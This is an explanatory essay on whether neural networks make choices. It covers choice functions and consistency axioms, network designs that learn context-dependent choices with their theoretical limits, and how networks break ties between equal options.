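# Can a neural network make a choice? Choice functions, decision mechanisms and machine agency

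## What is a choice function, and what is being asked of a neural network?

A choice function is a rule that takes a set of available options and returns one or more of them. Economists use choice functions to describe what people buy, social choice theorists use them to describe how groups settle on an outcome, and machine-learning researchers train programs to reproduce them from examples. Many of those programs are artificial neural networks, which turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Neural networks now pick moves in board games, words in sentences and answers in multiple-choice tests, and people commonly call this choosing. Whether the networks literally choose depends on what the word "choice" requires.

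### Options and menus

An option is something a chooser can take, and a menu is the set of options available on one occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on preferences defines a choice function by two conditions. Everything the function returns must come from the menu, and it must return at least one option if the menu is not empty. A rule that always returns the alphabetically first option satisfies both conditions, as does one that always returns the entire menu. The article informally describes the returned options as those that a deliberating agent has not ruled out, but the formal definition includes neither deliberation nor an agent.

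In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) explains what belongs on a menu by contrasting falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they believe or want. At the junction, whether the hiker turns left or right depends on their beliefs and desires and on how these combine into a decision, so the two paths are options and the fall is not. Schwarz adds that the description of an option should contain no information that the chooser lacks. If someone buys a lottery ticket without knowing that it will lose, their menu included buying a ticket but not buying a losing ticket.

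A single-valued choice function returns exactly one option from each menu. With three options, a, b and c, the menus with more than one option are the three pairs and the full set. Each pair has two possible answers and the full set has three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 such functions. The same multiplication works for any number of options, giving 20,736 functions for four options and more than 309 billion for five (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022, *Bounded rationality is rare*).

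Only 6 of the 24 functions come from a fixed ranking. Three options can be ranked in six ways, and each ranking gives one function, which returns the highest-ranked option on the menu. In 12 of the other 18, the choices from the three pairs fit a ranking, but the choice from the full set is not the top of that ranking. In the remaining 6, the choices from the pairs form a cycle, so whichever option the function returns from the full set, it rejects that option in one of the pairs. The table shows one function of each kind.

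| Menu | Ranking: a, then b, then c | Diner | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a | a | a |
| a, c | a | a | c |
| b, c | b | b | b |
| a, b, c | a | b | a |

Choice functions also appear in the axiom of choice, but menus like these do not need the axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Axiom of Choice* notes that one can prove by induction that a choice function exists for a finite collection of sets. The axiom matters for infinite collections, where that proof is not available.

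### Consistency from one menu to the next

Contraction consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen called property alpha, is the condition that separates the 6 functions from the 18. If a function returns an option from a menu, it must also return that option from any subset of that menu that contains it. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, restate Sen's 1971 result that a single-valued choice function satisfies this condition exactly when it is rationalisable, meaning that it always picks the best available option under one fixed ranking.

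The diner in the table is an old example from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, where a is chicken, b is steak tartare and c is frogs' legs. The diner orders chicken when the only other option is steak tartare, but switches to steak tartare when the menu also includes frogs' legs. This violates contraction consistency, because the diner chooses steak tartare from the full menu but not from the smaller one. The switch is still sensible. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) gives the usual explanation, that frogs' legs are a sign of a good restaurant, and a diner who trusts the kitchen is willing to risk raw beef.

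When a function can return several options at once, as it does when two are equally good, contraction consistency needs to be paired with a condition on enlarged menus, Sen's property beta. If a function returns two options together from one menu, then from any larger menu that contains the first it must return both or neither. One of Schenone's examples breaks this rule. A traveller finds both Brussels and Korea acceptable when they are the only destinations, but when Amsterdam is added, Korea is still acceptable and Brussels is not. The traveller never violates contraction consistency, but no single ranking can place Brussels both level with Korea and below it.

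Economists usually combine both properties in a single condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if a function returns x from a menu that also contains y, then it never returns y without x from any menu containing both. The axiom is equivalent to alpha and beta together, and it holds exactly when one complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed, accounts for everything the function returns. A single-valued function never returns two winners, so it satisfies beta automatically, and contraction consistency (alpha) is enough by itself.

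A chooser can violate a consistency condition without being at fault. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite guest declines an apple when it is the last fruit in the basket but takes it when there is also an orange. This violates contraction consistency, even though the guest follows the same rule of manners both times. If the option on the first menu is described as "the last piece of fruit" instead of "an apple", the violation disappears, because the two menus no longer share that option. Anyone who tests a machine for consistency must also decide how to describe the options.

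Passing the test is also stronger evidence when there are more options, because random choices are less likely to pass. If a device chose from each menu by a fair lottery, it would have a one in four chance of producing a rationalisable pattern with three options. By Giarlotta and colleagues' figures, the chance is about 12 in 10,000 with four options and about 4 in 10 billion with five.

### Policies

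Most neural networks compute policies and do not receive menus. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, with no explicit list of options. For example, a driving program may map camera images to steering angles, and a language model maps a text to a continuation. The language model's possible outputs are the same for every input, so strictly speaking its menu never changes.

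To get a choice function out of a policy, a researcher has to specify which inputs present which menus and which outputs count as choosing which option. The prompt "chicken or steak?" presents a menu of two only under such an interpretation, and a language model can reply "fish", which is not on the menu and so breaks the first condition in the definition. A menu is also a set, so its options have no order, but a prompt has to name one before the other. If a model's answer changes when "chicken or steak" becomes "steak or chicken", the answer is not a function of the menu. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires that a network for learning choice functions accept menus of any size and give the same result whatever order the options arrive in.

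### How a neural network turns an input into scores

The smallest part of a neural network is a unit, which takes in several numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results together with another number called the bias, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a standard textbook, gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87. The non-linear function in this example is a curve that squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, and it turns 0.87 into 0.70. A more common function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear function, a stack of units could do no more than a single weighted sum.

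Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. An activation is the list of numbers at one point inside the network while it processes an input. Researchers study activations to learn what happens inside a network, because activations change with every input while the weights stay fixed. The network's parameters are its weights and biases. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the textbook, mention models with many trillions.

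The last layer produces the logits, one raw score for each possible output. For a language model the possible outputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + exp(z(2)/T) + … + exp(z(n)/T)]

Here z(i) is the logit of output i, n is the number of possible outputs, and T is the temperature, which controls how evenly probability is spread across the outputs. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the formula with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and raising it to 10 makes the four probabilities nearly equal, between 0.23 and 0.27. Economists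 use the same formula for human choices, as one kind of random utility model.

A separate step then selects a word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it would still select "that" about once in twelve draws. The program adds the selected word to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

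A training program sets the weights, starting from values that produce poor predictions. It feeds the network stretches of real text and compares the network's probabilities with the word that came next. It then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that word. If the next word was "all", at 0.44, the penalty is about 0.8; if it was "that", at 0.08, about 2.5. The program works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on pairs of responses in which one has been marked as better, usually by people.

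A fixed list of logits ranks the words, so taking the highest-scoring word from any part of that list satisfies contraction consistency. But the logits are fixed only for one input. Adding frogs' legs to the prompt makes the network recompute every score, and the new scores may put steak above chicken where the old ones did not. Pfannschmidt and colleagues call such scores context-dependent. Researchers have to test whether a trained network's scores keep the same order from menu to menu.

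### Three claims

Someone who says that a network chose b over a may mean only that its outputs fit a choice function, so that it gives the same answer whenever it gets the same menu, and perhaps that all its answers are consistent with a single ranking. They may mean that the network carries out a choice procedure internally, for example by representing the options, scoring them and returning the one with the highest score. Or they may mean that the choice belongs to an agent, a system whose actions are explained by its own goals and its own picture of the world, although accounts differ on what this takes. Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as if it established another.

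A thermostat has two options, heating on and heating off. With the dial at 20 degrees and the room at 17, it switches the heating on every time. That output fits a choice function, which is trivially rationalisable because contraction consistency cannot fail when there are only two options. Inside an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools and closes an electrical contact. No part of the strip represents "off", and nothing compares "off" with "on". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who take preferences to be states of mind hold that machines and plants may behave in ways that fit a preference ranking without having any preferences.

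A conventional chess program compares moves by listing the legal ones, following each several turns ahead and scoring the resulting positions. It then returns the move with the best score. A programmer can point to the lines of code that do each job. A second program that looked up its moves in an enormous table copied from the first would play identically, but only the first would carry out this kind of choice procedure. Philosophers disagree about whether even the first program is an agent.

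Hardly anyone doubts that a person ordering in a restaurant is an agent, but the other two claims are less secure. She may behave like Luce and Raiffa's diner, so that no ranking fits her orders. She may also order chicken on Monday and steak on Thursday from the same menu, and then no single-valued choice function fits her orders either, even though she chose her dinner both times.

Her orders also don't show how she arrived at them. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) singles out two influential theories of how people choose when they do not simply maximise: limited attention and shortlisting. Under limited attention, a person has a fixed ranking but overlooks some options. Suppose she likes steak tartare best, then chicken, then frogs' legs, but notices the steak tartare only when frogs' legs are also on the menu. Her orders will match the diner's column in the table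 exactly, even though she infers nothing about the quality of the kitchen. Under shortlisting, a person discards options by one criterion and chooses among the rest by another. If she discards c whenever b is available, and otherwise prefers c to a and a to b, her choices will match the column headed "Circle".

Sometimes even a complete record of choices would not show how the chooser decides. Giarlotta and colleagues list three published models of what happens in the chooser's head. In the first, people sort options into categories before choosing; in the second, they discard whatever fails some psychological constraint; in the third, a large menu overwhelms them. All three allow exactly the same set of choice functions, so no pattern of orders could be evidence for one over the others. With a neural network, unlike a diner, researchers can record every activation and change any of them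 to see what happens to the output.

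## Can a neural network compute any choice function?

For a finite set of options the answer is yes, and some of the networks are small enough to build by hand. Take the diner who orders chicken until frogs' legs appear on the menu and then switches to steak tartare. Call chicken a, steak tartare b and frogs' legs d. The network has three inputs, m_a, m_b and m_d, each of which is 1 if the option is on the menu and 0 if it is not. It computes three scores:

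s_a = 1 − 10(1 − m_a)

s_b = 0.5 + m_d − 10(1 − m_b)

s_d = 0 − 10(1 − m_d)

The highest score wins. The final term in each line subtracts 10 points from any absent option, so an absent option never wins.

| Menu | s_a | s_b | s_d | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 0.5 | −10 | a |
| a, d | 1 | −8.5 | 0 | a |
| b, d | −9 | 1.5 | 0 | b |
| a, b, d | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | b |

All four choices match the diner's, and no fixed ranking could produce them. The network can make these choices because one connection adds m_d to the score of b. Without that connection, the options on the menu would always score 1, 0.5 and 0, so the network would follow the ranking a, b, d.

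### Any finite set of options

A slightly larger network can compute every choice function. Between the inputs and the scores, it has one unit for each possible menu, and each unit responds only to its own menu. The unit for the menu of a and b computes m_a + m_b − m_d − 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. It outputs 1 when the menu is exactly a and b. If either option is missing, or d is present, the sum drops by at least one and the output is 0. Each unit connects, with a weight of 1, to the option or options that the function returns from its menu, and the network returns every option that scores above 0.5.

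This network is in effect a look-up table. It needs 7 menu units for three options, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. *A Neural Network Based Choice Model for Assortment Optimization* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar figure for probabilistic choice, on the order of n × 2ⁿ parameters for a full table of n products.

No network design can avoid this growth if it has to cover every function. Ten options allow so many single-valued choice functions that specifying one takes about 2,290 bits, compared with about 22 for a ranking of the same options. A network that can compute any of these functions by changing only its weights needs at least that many bits to store them. With thirty options, it needs more than a billion. Smaller networks can compute some of the functions, and the practical question is which ones.

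### Menus of options the network has never met

The networks above have one input per option, so they cannot handle an option that nobody listed in advance. A network for a hotel-booking site, for example, must be able to handle a hotel that opened yesterday. The usual solution is to describe each option by a list of features, such as price, star rating and distance from the centre, and to use those features as the network's inputs.

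If the network takes all the features as one long list, nothing in its design makes it treat different orderings of the same hotels as the same menu. Ten hotels have 3,628,800 possible orderings. A simple remedy is to run the same small network on each hotel separately and compare the scores. This gives the same answer in any order and works for menus of any size. But each hotel's score then stays the same whatever else is on offer, so the network can only follow a ranking. The difficulty is letting the other hotels affect a score without letting their order affect it.

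Pfannschmidt and colleagues propose two designs that do this. They call one of them "first evaluate then aggregate", or FETA. It scores an option x on a menu Q by

U(x, Q) = U₀(x) + [1/(|Q| − 1)] × Σ U₁(x, y),

where the sum runs over every other option y on the menu and |Q| is the number of options. U₀ is the value of x by itself, and U₁ is a correction for the presence of y. Two small networks learn these two functions. Since the corrections enter as an average, their order makes no difference.

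In the paper's example, a starts at −0.8 and b at −0.7. The presence of b adds 1.2 to a, while a adds nothing to b. If the third option is c, it adds 0.8 to a and 1.2 to b, so a ends at −0.8 + (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.2 and b at −0.7 + (0 + 1.2)/2 = −0.1. If the third option is d, it adds nothing to a and 1.4 to b, so a ends at −0.2 and b at 0, which reverses the preference between them.

Pfannschmidt and colleagues prove that FETA cannot compute some choice functions on seven or more options, because it considers the other options one at a time. On menus of four, the lead of a over b is a constant K plus one contribution from each of the other two options, where C is the contribution of c, D is that of d, and so on. Suppose a function returns a from {a, b, c, d} and from {a, b, c, e}, but b from {a, b, d, e}. Then K + C + D and K + C + E are both positive, while K + D + E is negative. Adding the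 two positive sums and subtracting the negative one shows that K + 2C is positive. Now suppose the function does the reverse with f and g in place of d and e. The same steps show that K + 2C is negative. No values of K and C satisfy both conditions, so FETA cannot compute this function. A network like the diner's, with inputs wired straight to scores, cannot compute it either, because its scores are also sums of one-option effects.

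Adding layers loosens the restriction. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes a network whose layers square their activations, so L layers can represent the joint effect of up to 2^(L−1) other options. One layer can represent the effects of single options, as FETA does, and four layers can represent the joint effects of up to eight.

The other design of Pfannschmidt and colleagues, "first aggregate then evaluate" or FATE, summarises the menu before it scores anything:

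U(x, Q) = U′(x, average of φ(y) over all y on the menu).

Here φ is a network that turns each option into a list of numbers, and U′ is a network that scores x given the average of these lists. FATE also needs less computation than FETA on long menus, because it processes each option once, while FETA processes each pair of options.

FATE can express any choice function on finite menus, even if the options form an infinite list. The proof assigns each option its own prime number and lets φ be the logarithm of that prime. If a, b and d are assigned 2, 3 and 5, the average of φ is (ln 6)/2, about 0.90, for the menu of a and b, and (ln 30)/3, about 1.13, for the menu of all three. No two menus share an average, because a whole number factors into primes in only one way. U′ can therefore identify the menu from its average and return whatever scores the choice function requires. The proof shows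 that a solution exists, but the construction is impractical because it needs unlimited numerical precision and a U′ that stores an answer for every menu.

Pfannschmidt and colleagues trained both designs on menus with known right answers and on records of human choices, and compared the results with those of RankNet, a network that scores each option alone. The table gives the percentage of test menus on which each network picked the correct option.

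| Task | FETA | FATE | RankNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The point closest overall to the other points | 84.6 | 88.1 | 53.1 |
| The handwritten digit that appears only once | 97.2 | 95.4 | 13.4 |
| The handwritten digit that appears most often | 90.8 | 66.9 | 28.4 |
| A person's favourite of ten kinds of sushi | 29.5 | 32.2 | 27.2 |
| The hotel a customer booked on Expedia | 21.5 | 20.3 | 21.0 |

RankNet barely beats guessing at finding the unique digit, because it scores each image separately, and whether a 7 is unique depends entirely on the other nine images. Taking the other options into account helps much less in predicting people's choices of sushi and hotels. Either the other options have little effect on these choices, or the networks fail to capture that effect.

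The designs also worked on menu sizes they had not been trained on. The researchers trained the networks on menus of ten points and tested them on menus of 3 to 21. On the closest-point task, FETA did better on larger menus once its scores were corrected for the lower odds of guessing right. That task gets easier as points fill the space, because the answer is then usually near the middle. On a harder geometrical task, every network got worse as menus grew, but FETA and FATE declined more slowly than most of the others.

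### What the approximation theorems cover

Many choice models return probabilities instead of a single option, which raises the question of which patterns of probability a network can match. The simplest such model, a softmax over fixed scores, has a well-known weakness that Wang, Cai and colleagues illustrate with a shop that sells one product. In their example, 60% of customers buy the product and 40% buy nothing. When the shop adds an identical copy, the buyers split evenly between the two, and 40% of customers still buy nothing. A softmax over fixed scores cannot reproduce this because it must keep the ratio of customers who buy nothing to those who buy the original product the same on both menus. Fitted to 8,000 simulated purchases, it predicted that 46% of customers would buy nothing before the copy was added and 32% after. A one-layer neural network that took the menu into account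 predicted 42% in both cases.

A general random utility model handles the copy correctly because its random disturbances can rise and fall together for similar products. Aouad and Désir (2022), in *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks*, designed a network called a RUMnet to cover this whole class of models. One part computes a product's utility to a customer from the features of both and from attributes that the seller cannot observe, such as the customer's mood. K small networks each supply one possible version of the product's unobserved attributes, and another K do the same for the customer's. The RUMnet adds random noise to the utilities, calculates the choice probabilities for each of the K × K combinations, and averages them.

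Aouad and Désir prove that a RUMnet can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired, and that every RUMnet is itself a random utility model. They assume that features stay within a closed and bounded range, that utility is bounded and uniformly continuous in its inputs, and that menus have a maximum size. They also assume that ties have zero probability and that the hidden attributes of customers and products are independent given the visible features.

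The second half of their result implies that a RUMnet cannot approximate the diner's choices. In every random utility model of this kind, adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely, a property called regularity. Suppose a RUMnet imitates the diner with an error of at most e on each menu. It must give steak tartare a probability of at most e when chicken is the only alternative, and at least 1 − e once frogs' legs are available. By regularity, the second probability cannot exceed the first, so e is at least one half. The same argument applies to every single-valued function that violates contraction consistency. Of the 24 single-valued functions on three options, RUMnets can approximate the 6 that follow a ranking and none of the other 18.

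The Transformer Choice Net does not have this restriction. A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. In a step called attention, it updates its representation of each item with a weighted average of information from other items. Language models also encode each word's position in the text, but the Choice Net omits position so that the order of items has no effect. In *Transformer Choice Net*, Wang, Li and Talluri (2026) assume that features come from a closed and bounded range, that menus are limited in size, and that the target probabilities come from a softmax over utilities. They also assume that these utilities vary continuously with the features of everything on the menu, and that reordering the menu only reorders the utilities. Under these assumptions, for any tolerance, however small, some Transformer Choice Net matches the target probabilities on every menu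 to within that tolerance.

Their proof makes little use of attention. They first show that a function of an option's own features and a sum over the whole menu can approximate that option's utility. This function has nearly the same form as FATE. They then set all the attention weights equal, so that attention computes an average, and scale the average up to a sum. Ordinary layers compute everything else. Transformers are useful in practice largely because attention can weight some items more than others, but the theorem would hold without that ability.

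This theorem covers the diner's choices, but not a rule that takes whatever comes first on the list, or a discontinuous rule. "Buy the cheaper one" is discontinuous because it switches abruptly when one price passes the other, and a continuous function can imitate it only outside a narrow band around equal prices. Two options with identical features always receive equal scores, so the network cannot favour one of them.

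Neither theorem shows how much internal structure a network needs to break away from a ranking. Xiao and Jia (2026), in *Consideration Circuits*, study this with networks made entirely of softmax units. Some units choose from the menu, and later units choose among the results of earlier ones. Their test case is the compromise effect, which researchers have observed in shoppers. Let a be a cheap basic camera, b an expensive excellent one and c something in between. The middle camera loses to each of the others in a pair but wins when all three are available. Five units are enough, and one arrangement that works is the following:

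| Unit | Chooses from | Its ranking | Menu a, c | Menu b, c | Menu a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the menu | c, a, b | c | c | c |
| 2 | the menu | a, b, c | a | b | a |
| 3 | the menu | b, a, c | a | b | b |
| 4 | results of 1 and 2 | b, c, a | c | b | c |
| 5 | results of 3 and 4 | a, c, b | a | b | c |

Each unit follows a fixed ranking, but the output of unit 5 does not follow any fixed ranking. On this task, a single softmax unit would have an error of at least 2 − √2 (about 59%), and any random utility model would have an error of at least 50%.

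The circuit has three stages, since unit 5 depends on unit 4, which depends on units 1 and 2. Xiao and Jia prove that two stages can also get as close as desired, but the weights must grow faster as the error shrinks. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% requires the largest weights to grow roughly fifteenfold with two stages, and by about half with three. Adding more units to a two-stage circuit does not remove the difference.

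They also prove that three stages can approximate every single-valued choice function, provided that the features meet two conditions. First, no option's features may lie in the middle of the others', because a unit that scores options by a weighted sum of features always gives its highest score to an option at the edge. If camera c were exactly halfway between a and b in every feature, no unit could pick it out with near certainty. Second, no menu may be a shifted copy of another, as when every camera costs £10 more, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change softmax's output. For N options, the three-stage construction uses up to 2^(N+1) units, which is 2,048 for ten options, so the number of units grows about as fast as the table of menus. A four-stage version uses m² + m + 3 units for m menus, or 423 for twenty menus, which is far fewer when only a few of the possible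 menus ever occur.

### Which choice functions can a network learn?

All these theorems concern what a network could compute with suitable weights. Training has to find those weights from examples of choices, which may not be enough to determine the function. Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, showed that rationalisable choice functions can be learned from a number of examples that grows only in proportion to the number of options.

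A ranking takes fewer examples to learn than an arbitrary choice rule, most clearly when every menu is a pair and a teacher picks the examples. To convey a ranking of 100 options, the teacher can show the choice between the first and second, the second and third, and so on. These 99 examples settle all 4,950 pairs, because if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. Learning an arbitrary rule would take all 4,950 examples because, as Salant (2007) points out in *On the learnability of majority rule*, for any missing pair there are two rules that agree on every other pair and disagree on that one.

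Training data do not come from such a teacher, so Kalai used a standard called probably approximately correct learning. Examples arrive at random, and the learner adopts any function from the permitted class that fits them. The class is learnable from a given number of examples if, with high probability, every function that fits them also predicts most future choices correctly. Both probabilities are set in advance, for instance at 95% confidence of being right 99% of the time. The number of examples must be enough for any true function in the class, however often each menu comes up. Kalai also proved that rationalisable functions are optimal by this standard among all classes that treat the options alike, meaning that relabelling the options in any function in the class always gives a function in the same class.

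This is because data can easily contradict a ranking. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the size of the largest sample that could not falsify a theory, whatever choices were observed. Take choices from pairs again. With 100 options, 99 pairs can form a chain, and some ranking will fit any choices from those pairs. Any 100 pairs must include a closed loop, such as a with b, b with c, and c with a, and no ranking fits choosing a over b, b over c, and c over a. So the dimension for rankings of 100 options is 99. The number of random examples needed for learning grows roughly in line with this dimension.

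Any set of examples with one answer per menu is consistent with some unrestricted choice function. Ten options give 1,013 menus with at least two options, and the function's answers on 1,012 of them imply nothing about its answer on the last. If the function were picked at random from all possible ones, no network would do better on average than guessing when given menus it had not seen. A larger network or a better training method would not help, because the data don't contain the necessary information.

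A choice function can be learnable without being rationalisable. Salant studied committees of three that decide between pairs of options by majority vote, where each member has a ranking. Such a committee can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which no single ranking could produce. In the worst case, an observer must see the committee's decision on every pair to learn its choices exactly. But learning them approximately takes a number of random examples proportional to the number of options, as it does for a single ranking, because the decisions depend on only three rankings.

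Whether a network learns a function also depends on how well its design suits that function. Pfannschmidt and colleagues simplified the unique-digit task by replacing the images with plain codes, and gave FETA and FATE about 2,850 parameters each and an unlimited supply of new examples. FETA reached 100% accuracy within 100 rounds of training. FATE, which can express every choice function in principle, stopped at a little over 60%, but it also learned the task perfectly when given 5,985 parameters and up to 400 rounds. FETA learned faster despite its weaker theoretical guarantee, probably because checking uniqueness means comparing digits in pairs, which FETA is built to do.

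Xiao and Jia compared several recent designs on records of hotel choices from the websites Expedia and Trivago. They trained each model on earlier searches and tested it on later ones. The table shows each model's average penalty on the test data, where lower is better. The penalty is calculated as in language-model training, but for the hotel the customer chose instead of the next word.

| Model | Parameters | Expedia | Trivago |
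|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over fixed scores | 8 | 2.657 | 2.640 |
| RUMnet | about 4,500 | 2.667 | 2.444 |
| DeepHalo | about 201,000 | 2.959 | 2.414 |
| Transformer Choice Net | 20,000 to 37,000 | 2.691 | 2.410 |
| Consideration circuit, 63 units | 503 | 2.598 | 2.433 |

On Trivago the Transformer Choice Net did best, and all four of the more flexible models clearly beat the plain softmax. On Expedia the plain softmax, with its eight parameters, beat every model except the circuit. The likely explanation is that Expedia's data changed more over time. A flexible model can learn patterns that hold in earlier searches but not in later ones. A program trained to tell earlier searches from later ones scored 0.84 on Expedia and 0.56 on Trivago, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

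The number of parameters does not account for the difference. When Xiao and Jia cut DeepHalo and the Transformer Choice Net to about 1,500 parameters, both still did worse than the plain softmax on Expedia. When they enlarged the circuit to 44,000 parameters, its results hardly changed. Xiao and Jia suggest that the circuit benefits from choosing in stages, which restricts the patterns it can learn.

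## How does a network choose between equal options?

If a network returns its highest-scoring option, the scores alone don't determine its choice when two options tie for the top score. Near-ties are also difficult, because scores vary smoothly while the choice has to switch abruptly, as it does under the rule "buy the cheaper one". A network that ignores listing order, such as the Transformer Choice Net, has to score identical options equally, so something other than their merits has to decide between them.

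### Why a decision can take too long

Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, is a donkey that stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) turns the story into a mathematical argument. One bale is at position 0 and the other at position 1, and a donkey that starts at either bale stays there and eats. The donkey's position after a fixed time, such as the number of days it takes to starve, depends continuously on where it started, which means that a small enough change in the start makes only a small change in the finish. As the starting position moves from 0 to 1, the final position must therefore pass through every point in between. So for any time limit, there is a range of starting points from which the donkey has reached neither bale when time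 runs out. Lamport's general principle is that no mechanism can be guaranteed to turn a continuously varying input into one of several separate outcomes within a fixed time.

The usual suggestion, a rule for doubtful cases such as "if you can't decide, go left", doesn't solve the problem because the donkey must first decide whether its case is doubtful, and that decision has borderline cases of its own. Another suggestion is noise, since tiny vibrations will topple a ball balanced on a knife edge, but Lamport replies that vibrations can also push a falling ball back towards the edge. Noise prevents anyone from starving the donkey on purpose, though it may still starve by accident. Some quantum measurements have only two possible results, such as an electron's spin being up or down, so Lamport also examines a device that would decide by sending the electron to one of two detectors. To get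 an answer in limited time, the device has to confine the electron, and the uncertainty principle then leaves some chance that the electron flies between the detectors and hits neither.

A network of two units shows how the delay arises. Usher and McClelland (2001), in *The time course of perceptual choice*, modelled human decisions with one unit for each option. Each unit adds up noisy evidence for its option, loses some of its total through a leak, and suppresses the other unit. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* gives the equations, which without the noise are

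dy₁/dt = μ₁ − k·y₁ − w·y₂

dy₂/dt = μ₂ − k·y₂ − w·y₁

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two totals, μ₁ and μ₂ are the incoming evidence, k is the strength of the leak and w is the strength of the suppression. If the evidence is equal, subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap between the totals changes at a rate of g times the gap, where g = w − k is the growth rate. When suppression is stronger than the leak, g is positive and a starting gap d₀ grows to d₀ × exp(gt) after time t.

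If g is 1 and the network decides when the gap reaches 1, a starting gap of 0.1 takes 2.3 units of time to reach a decision, and a gap of 0.001 takes 6.9. Each tenfold reduction in the starting gap adds 2.3 units, and a gap of exactly 0 never grows. Unequal evidence only changes the starting gap at which the network stays undecided. If the evidence favours the first option by 0.2 and the second unit starts 0.2 ahead, the two effects cancel and the gap stays at 0.2.

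A head start of this kind may explain some human behaviour. Gao, Tortell and McClelland (2011), in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, told people before each trial which of two answers would pay more if correct, and then signalled when to respond. People favoured the higher-paying answer most when they responded early. Of three ways to add reward to the model, only a head start for the better-paid option fitted this pattern.

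Long delays are rare. If starting gaps are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 1 decision in 22,000 is still unfinished at time 10, and about 1 in 485 million at time 20. Lamport accepts that no experiment could show that a decision might never finish. In practice, decisions occasionally take far longer than expected. A circuit that normally decides within a microsecond can hang for milliseconds if a tester finds its point of balance. In a note on the history of *Buridan’s Principle*, Lamport also describes a psychologist whose formula gave an infinite decision time when the options were equal. Without mentioning this, the psychologist drew a finite curve through the data.

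Neural networks on digital computers don't get stuck like this. A language model puts every token through the same number of layers, and the program then compares the stored scores in a fixed time. This is consistent with Lamport's principle, because the stored numbers do not vary continuously. Each bit in memory is a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the computer's clock ensures that a circuit reads the voltage only after it has settled. The difficulty arises instead where a continuous signal becomes digital, such as when a camera turns light into numbers, or when an outside device signals the computer at an arbitrary moment. If the voltage is halfway between the two ranges, one circuit may read it as 0 and another as 1. Engineers allow extra time for the voltage to settle, which makes this failure much rarer than other faults.

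Digital arithmetic rounds numbers, so two slightly different scores can come out exactly equal. The program then follows a rule set by its programmers, commonly to take the option stored first. The program always finishes on time, but the rule breaks the tie without regard to what the options are.

### Why an order-blind network cannot break a tie

Suppose a menu lists two identical hotels. Swapping them leaves the list unchanged, so the score at each position stays the same. But in an order-blind network, each hotel keeps its score when it moves, so the swap also exchanges the two scores. The scores must therefore be equal. This holds for every order-blind design, including FETA and FATE, however large the network is and however long it is trained.

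It may not matter which of two identical hotels a network returns, but symmetry also causes problems when the options differ. For example, suppose a round room has two exits directly opposite each other. We want a rule that picks one exit based only on where the exits are, not on their order in a list. The rule should also be continuous, meaning that moving the exits slightly moves the picked position only slightly.

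No such rule exists. Suppose the two exits rotate slowly through half a turn, so that each ends where the other began. The rule cannot switch exits on the way, because its output would then jump across the room, so its output must follow the same exit to the other's starting position. But the exits now occupy the same two positions as at the start, so the rule must also return the position it picked originally, and it cannot return both. A rule such as "take the more northerly exit" avoids this contradiction only by being discontinuous, since its output jumps when the exits lie due east and west of each other.

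The same problem affects canonicalisation, a common way of making networks order-blind by sorting the options into a standard order before the network receives them. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) shows that no continuous method exists for two or more items that each have two or more features. The round room illustrates the simplest case. If a continuous standard order existed, we could pick an exit continuously by taking the first one in that order.

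Sorting plain numbers is continuous, because two numbers swap places only when they are equal, so the swap causes no jump in the sorted list. Sorting hotels by price is not continuous, because two hotels with the same price can have different star ratings, and those ratings abruptly swap places in the list when one hotel's price passes the other's.

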